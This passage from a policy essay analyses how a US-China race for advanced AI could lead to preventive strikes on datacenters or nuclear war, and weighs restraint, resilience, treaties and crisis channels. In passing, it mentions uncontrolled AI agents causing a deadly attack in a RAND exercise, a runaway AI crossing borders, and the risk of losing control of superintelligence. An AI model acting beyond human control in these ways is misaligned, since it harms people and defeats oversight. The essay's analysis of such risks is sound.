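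In another experiment, reported in *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they would prefer a conventional or a nuclear strike to destroy a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. About 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike when both options were 90 percent likely to work. That share rose to 39 percent when the conventional strike's chance of success fell to 70 percent, and to a small majority when it fell to 45 percent.

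Many people therefore seem to oppose using nuclear weapons less on principle than because other weapons would work as well. If conventional bombs could not reach a buried datacenter, public opinion might not stop a president from using a nuclear weapon. But these figures probably overstate how many people would support a nuclear strike on a Chinese datacenter, because China, unlike a terrorist group in Syria, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

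### Forecasts of war and nuclear use

Forecasts of nuclear war differ partly because forecasters are asked different questions. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with very good records of predicting world events, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert put the chance at 5 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent, or about 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year if spread evenly over the period.

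The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025) surveyed several hundred strategists, of whom 48 percent expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years and about 40 percent expected a world war. The share of people who expect an event can be much higher than the average probability they give it. If 48 percent of a group put the chance at 60 percent and the rest put it at 5 percent, the average would be 31 percent. The nuclear question also covered any use of a weapon, including a single one exploded over the sea.

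These forecasts cover every cause of nuclear war, so they cannot show how much of the risk comes from AI. They are still a useful check on estimates for AI alone. For example, an estimate of a 5 percent chance that an attack over AI will kill more than 10 million people by 2045 would equal the median expert's estimate for all causes combined.

### Delaney's estimate, step by step

Delaney's estimate comes closest to quantifying how an AI lead could result in conflict. He estimates a one in four chance that Chinese sabotage holds back American AI, which is the product of three probabilities. The first is a 70 percent chance that China expects to become almost powerless, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. The second is a 60 percent chance that China then delays American AI by at least six months, and the third is a 60 percent chance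 that the United States then backs down.

Delaney expects China's understanding of AI to grow, but notes that influential people there are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might therefore be taken by surprise. It might also hold back because it expected to catch up quickly, or because its leaders found such a drastic step hard to take. He thinks the United States would probably back down because its public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China.

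Multiplying the probabilities gives four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to become powerless | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not delay American AI by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China delays American AI, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China delays American AI, and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

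The danger of war seems greatest in the last row, so a rough estimate of the nuclear risk multiplies that row's 17 percent by the chance that such a confrontation leads to nuclear use. Delaney does not estimate that chance. For illustration, the overall risk would be about 0.8 percent if that chance were 5 percent, and about 5 percent if it were 30 percent. Delaney's headline figure, the 25 percent in the third row, is not the chance of war.

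Small changes in Delaney's own figures also affect the estimate. If each of his three probabilities is off by up to 10 percentage points, the chance of the last outcome could be from 9 to 28 percent. Combined with a 5 to 30 percent chance of nuclear use, the overall risk would range from about 0.5 to 8 percent.

The calculation probably overstates the danger of the last outcome, because that outcome includes sabotage that never goes beyond cyberattacks. An American government that refused to back down might respond only by repairing its systems, continuing its research and imposing sanctions. Suppose that nine in ten of these confrontations involved only cyberattacks and each had a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, while the rest involved missiles and each had a 20 percent chance. The average chance would be 2.9 percent, and the overall risk would be about 0.5 percent. More than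 two-thirds of that risk would come from the confrontations that involved missiles.

However, the second row of the table could also include cases of war. If China fired missiles at American datacenters and gained only three months, the calculation would treat this as though China had not acted, even though the United States might still retaliate.

### Why the probabilities depend on each other

Delaney defines each probability as conditional on the earlier steps, but he also treats the three steps as largely independent. He notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response. This dependence could make war less likely than his figures suggest.

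Suppose the American government is equally likely to be cautious or determined. A cautious government would always back down, and a determined one would back down 20 percent of the time. The average is 60 percent, which matches Delaney's estimate. If China can tell which kind of government it faces, it might attack a cautious one 90 percent of the time and a determined one 30 percent of the time, which also averages 60 percent. If the first step still has a 70 percent chance, the chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down is about 8 percent, half the earlier figure. The chance that sabotage succeeds peacefully rises from 25 to 34 percent.

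A crisis over something else could have the opposite effect. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Such a war could also make the United States less willing to back down and bring both countries closer to using nuclear weapons. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this could matter.

| | Peace (80% chance) | War over Taiwan (20% chance) | Average |
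|---|---|---|---|
| China delays American AI | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| United States refuses to back down | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| The confrontation leads to nuclear use | 2% | 20% | 5.6% |

Multiplying the averages together with the 70 percent chance for the first step gives a nuclear risk of about 0.9 percent. Calculating the risk separately for peace and war and then combining the results gives 2.4 percent. More than nine-tenths of that risk comes from cases where the two countries are already at war, even though war is much less likely than peace. On these estimates, preventing a war over Taiwan would reduce the nuclear danger from AI more than making peacetime sabotage a little less likely.

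None of these calculations includes Russian sabotage or an American attack on China to preserve a monopoly on AGI, the motive that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely. An estimate of the total risk would have to include both cases, but Delaney does not estimate either.

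## Alternatives to threatening attack

Delaney's estimate takes governments' policies as given, but governments could make several of the steps towards nuclear war less likely without threatening anyone. A country ahead in AI can try to show its rivals that they will survive its lead. It can also make its AI industry harder to cripple, agree to limits on what anyone builds, or keep talking to its rivals so that an accident does not lead to war.

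### Showing restraint

A government that thinks a rival's lead in AI is decisive may still not attack if it expects the rival to leave it alone. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could create that expectation. They use "trampling" to mean threatening another country's survival with overwhelming AI, and they define restraint as deciding not to trample rivals even when it would be easy. If rivals believed in American restraint, the chain would stop before its third step, the attack.

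A bare promise would not convince rivals, because a state that grows stronger can break its word. Patell and Guest therefore look for costly signals, which either reveal a state's intentions through what it is willing to give up or make later aggression less attractive to it. Spending money does not work as a signal. A peaceful American government might pay $50 billion to avoid a preventive war, but one that secretly planned to dominate the world would have even more reason to pay, so rivals would learn nothing about its intentions.

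A public promise is better in principle, because breaking it damages a country's reputation. But the damage would have to outweigh everything an aggressive government could gain from domination. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries might by then be too weak to impose a penalty. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem.

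They also describe a type-shift problem, which is that a country's leaders or their aims can change. A rival might trust the current president but not the next one. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival holds back only if

p ≤ c/V

where p is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time it has overwhelming AI, c is what a preventive war would cost the rival, and V is what the rival would lose if trampled. If c is 10 and V is 100, the rival will accept a chance of up to 10 percent. Few governments could be that sure about another country's politics several years ahead.

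But this condition assumes that the United States is certain to gain overwhelming power and that an attack would certainly prevent it. If the rival saw a 40 percent chance of the United States gaining such power, it would accept a 25 percent chance of aggression without attacking. If its attack also had a 50 percent chance of working, it would accept a 50 percent chance of aggression. This fits Patell and Guest's conclusion that restraint is hard to prove to a rival that expects the worst but much easier to prove to one that is unsure.

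A foreclosure guarantee would go further by removing the ability to trample anyone. In Patell and Guest's example, an American developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specification, the document that sets out how its AI should behave, and train the model to refuse requests such as helping to disable China's nuclear forces. The rule would be a mild sign of good intentions even if the developer could easily remove it, and it would be a guarantee if every American AI system always obeyed it.

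Nobody can yet provide that guarantee. Training does not reliably make models follow their specifications, and anyone who has a model's files can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. China would also need to know that the United States had no secret models without the rule. Even a model that followed the rule could help invent a sensor that the armed forces later used to hunt submarines, or help build a successor that did not follow it. Making the rule permanent would also be dangerous, because developers may need to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong.

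Some of Patell and Guest's other measures need no new technology. Congress could require presidents to consult it before using force, which they have not always done. American presidents attacked Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without its prior approval. The wording of the requirement would matter. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it would not have covered bombing a rival's datacenters in a single night.

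The United States could also adopt a policy against first strikes, which Patell and Guest define as attacks meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. That would reassure a rival worried about its nuclear forces, but it would not clearly rule out a raid on datacenters, which would leave those forces intact. Burdette and Demelash think a state with a monopoly on AGI is the most likely to attack, so a leading state that wanted to show restraint would also have to promise not to bomb its rivals' AI projects.

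One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is to place many American AI chips in a country the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could destroy them if the United States trampled a rival. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept this today. Less demanding measures could still help with a rival that has doubts about American intentions, but would do little to reassure one convinced it will be trampled.

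### Resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. It has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.
- The United States learns as much as it can about Chinese progress and about dangerous AI incidents.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall far behind.
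- It makes its AI industry, and society as a whole, better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

Mazarr considers the last part the most important. It would break the chain at the third step by making an attack look pointless. He compares it to the Cold War's secure second-strike forces and thinks MAIM reverses their logic by making the threat to attack first a permanent policy.

The plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no country will face a single moment when it must act or be defeated. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expect a sudden jump might still be tempted to attack. Parrack's figures for automated research give a reason to doubt the plan's assumption, because they imply that a six-month lead could grow to seventeen months within a year.

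Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy depends less on the pace of progress. It aims to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. Besides protecting the AI industry, it would develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Countries that are behind could do the same. If China could keep its submarines hidden and its command systems working against a more advanced American AI, the American lead would look less decisive, and the chain would break at its first step. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that nuclear deterrence already keeps the United States secure in this way, despite China's ambitions in AI.

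Protecting datacenters is more likely to cause alarm. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, argues that rivals should remain able to disrupt each other's projects. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival can keep up without fighting if it can steal the leader's research, but may turn to force if the leader shuts out its spies.

The timing of the work matters too. Suppose a rival sees a 20 percent chance that a project will let the leader dominate it, which would be a loss of 100. An attack would mean a loss of 15, including the risk of nuclear war, and would certainly stop the project unless the datacenters are hardened. In a year, the rival will know whether the project is dangerous.

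| Leader's datacenters | Expected loss from attacking now | Expected loss from waiting | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain exposed | 15 | 0.2 × 15 = 3 | Wait, and attack only if the project is dangerous |
| Will be hardened within the year | 15 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Attack now |
| Already hardened | 15 + 20 = 35 | 20 | Do not attack |

Finished defences protect the leader best, but building them can provoke the attack they are meant to prevent. In this example, the rival would let the work go ahead if it saw less than a 15 percent chance of danger, or if its losses from attacking would exceed 20. The leader would therefore do better to harden its datacenters early, while its AI still seems fairly harmless. Spreading new datacenters across many ordinary sites might also cause less alarm than burying one enormous project, because the rival would have no obvious deadline for attacking.

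Mazarr's measures also include hiding parts of the AI industry. This would make an attack harder, but it would also make it harder for China to see that an American project was harmless. Each country would like to see its rival's projects while hiding its own, but both cannot have this. Openness about what the projects were doing would probably do more than secrecy to prevent false alarms, and spare capacity and copies of data in other places could provide much of the protection that secrecy offers.

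Resilience also doesn't end the AI race, which Hendrycks and Khoja, in AI Frontiers, blame for the danger of conflict. Better defences would discourage a cautious rival more than a desperate one.

### Agreeing not to race

Katzke and Futerman would remove the reason for an attack by having no state build AI that would give it a decisive lead. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence believe that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, a rival would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival and might attack it, so a race would bring about the danger it was supposed to avert.

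They see three ways in which the United States might race without much risk of war, and find a problem with each. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing. It might keep its project secret, but the datacenters would be too large to hide. Or China might expect to win and so have no reason to attack, but the race would then be so close that the United States would have no time for safety.

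Governments could still be stuck in a race that none of them wants, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the race is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Their example gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and the other 0, but their printed table swaps these two figures. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that the other will too. Even inspections that are far from perfect could therefore make an agreement work.

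That conclusion depends on racing alone being worth very little, because it could lead to war or to an AI that nobody controls. If a government valued racing alone at 9 instead of 2, it would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other side would cooperate. Above 10, racing would always be better, and the prisoner's dilemma would return, as in Root's first model, where both countries choose sabotage. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a self-interested United States builds superintelligence despite a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise. An agreement would have to lower the US estimate of the chance that China will build it.

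To check compliance, governments could use satellites to look for very large datacenters, hire outside auditors, protect whistleblowers and build monitoring into chips. Inspections have often failed in arms control because a country that reveals enough to prove its compliance may also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would matter less for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian work. Countries could also keep training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI.

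A superintelligence project may be harder to distinguish from ordinary AI development now than when Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024. Today's leading developers are commercial companies that use the same kinds of chips for research and for serving customers, and such a project might look like the next version of an ordinary product. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that training across many sites, or with much less compute, would also make an agreement harder to verify. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check than a ban on superintelligence, but it would also stop some useful work.

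### Enforcing a ban by force

Some advocates of a ban would use military force against states that broke it. In a 2023 article for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs, though he did not call for nuclear strikes. A draft international agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research towards superintelligence. As a last resort, members could take military action against any state trying to build it, including one that had not joined.

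Such a treaty could make an attack less likely than MAIM would. Governments would agree in advance on what was forbidden, and they could count chips and inspect datacenters instead of guessing how capable a rival's AI had become. The early limits would also leave time for warnings and sanctions. If the United States and China both took part, neither would need to fear the other's lead, and they could act together against a smaller country.

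The remaining nuclear danger would depend on who broke the agreement. Most countries that might build a forbidden datacenter have no nuclear weapons, so bombing a datacenter there would carry little risk of nuclear war. If China, Russia or the United States broke the agreement, the others would again be considering an attack on a nuclear power. They would have better evidence and a stronger case for acting, but the country they attacked could retaliate just as it could without the agreement.

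In the invented example used earlier for MAIM, the chance of an attack was 5 percent without a new policy. Suppose a treaty cut the chance that a nuclear power would bid for AI dominance to 10 percent, but its members' commitment to enforcement raised the chance of an attack on any violator to 50 percent. The overall chance of an attack would still be 5 percent. The treaty would reduce the danger only if it deterred more violations or if its members were less likely to attack a nuclear-armed violator.

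A treaty would also not make every such attack legal. States can accept limits and penalties for themselves, but they cannot remove the rights of a country that does not join. Bombing that country would still be legal only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that an agreement would need military enforcement. They argue that if everyone understood that a race would be disastrous, no government would want to break the agreement as long as it expected others to keep it. This is persuasive if the situation is a trust dilemma. If some government thinks it could win the race safely, the threat of force becomes more necessary, and also more likely to start a war.

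### Talks and crisis channels

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, which could help at the fourth and fifth steps of the chain, after something has gone wrong. Trump and Xi reached the agreement at a summit in September 2026 (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In written statements, both governments said they had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

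The two statements are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The White House told reporters the leaders had agreed to use the American term, which the Trump administration applies to all AI. This could cause confusion in a crisis, since most specialists use "superintelligence" much more narrowly.

In describing the dialogue and the channel, neither government mentions attacks on datacenters, sabotage or limits on AI development, and neither says what counts as an incident. A runaway AI that crossed borders would presumably count, but it is less clear whether China could use the channel to ask about a ruined training run, or whether the United States would answer.

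Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement resembles a narrower understanding from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

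Human involvement could keep automated weapons from escalating a small clash before anyone could intervene. It would do little to stop a preventive strike on AI, because leaders would order that attack themselves after weeks or months of discussion.

The leaders made less progress on the causes of the race. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). A verified limit on development, of the kind Katzke and Futerman want, therefore looks unlikely soon.

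A crisis channel could still be valuable. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players who suspected China of a deadly attack later learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. Quickly exchanging credible evidence could have kept them from preparing for war against the wrong enemy. Patell and Guest add that regular talks can show a government whether its rivals believe its promises and whether they are considering an attack.

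Crisis communication channels fail if nobody answers or if nobody believes what the other side says. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. A government that had just lost a datacenter might suspect that its attacker was using the channel to gain time. The channel would be more useful if officials had already used it for minor incidents and agreed on what information to share.

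The two governments could go further by promising not to attack each other's datacenters, as Mazarr suggests. India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement for nuclear facilities in 1988, and they have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992, even in years when they were close to war. The United States and China would give away little by listing their largest datacenters, because satellites already reveal them. They would have to decide whether the agreement covered cyberattacks and datacenters that do military work. The agreement would be hardest to keep when one side feared that the other was gaining a decisive lead. But it would make a limited raid harder to present as acceptable, and a government that withdrew from it would give its rival some warning.
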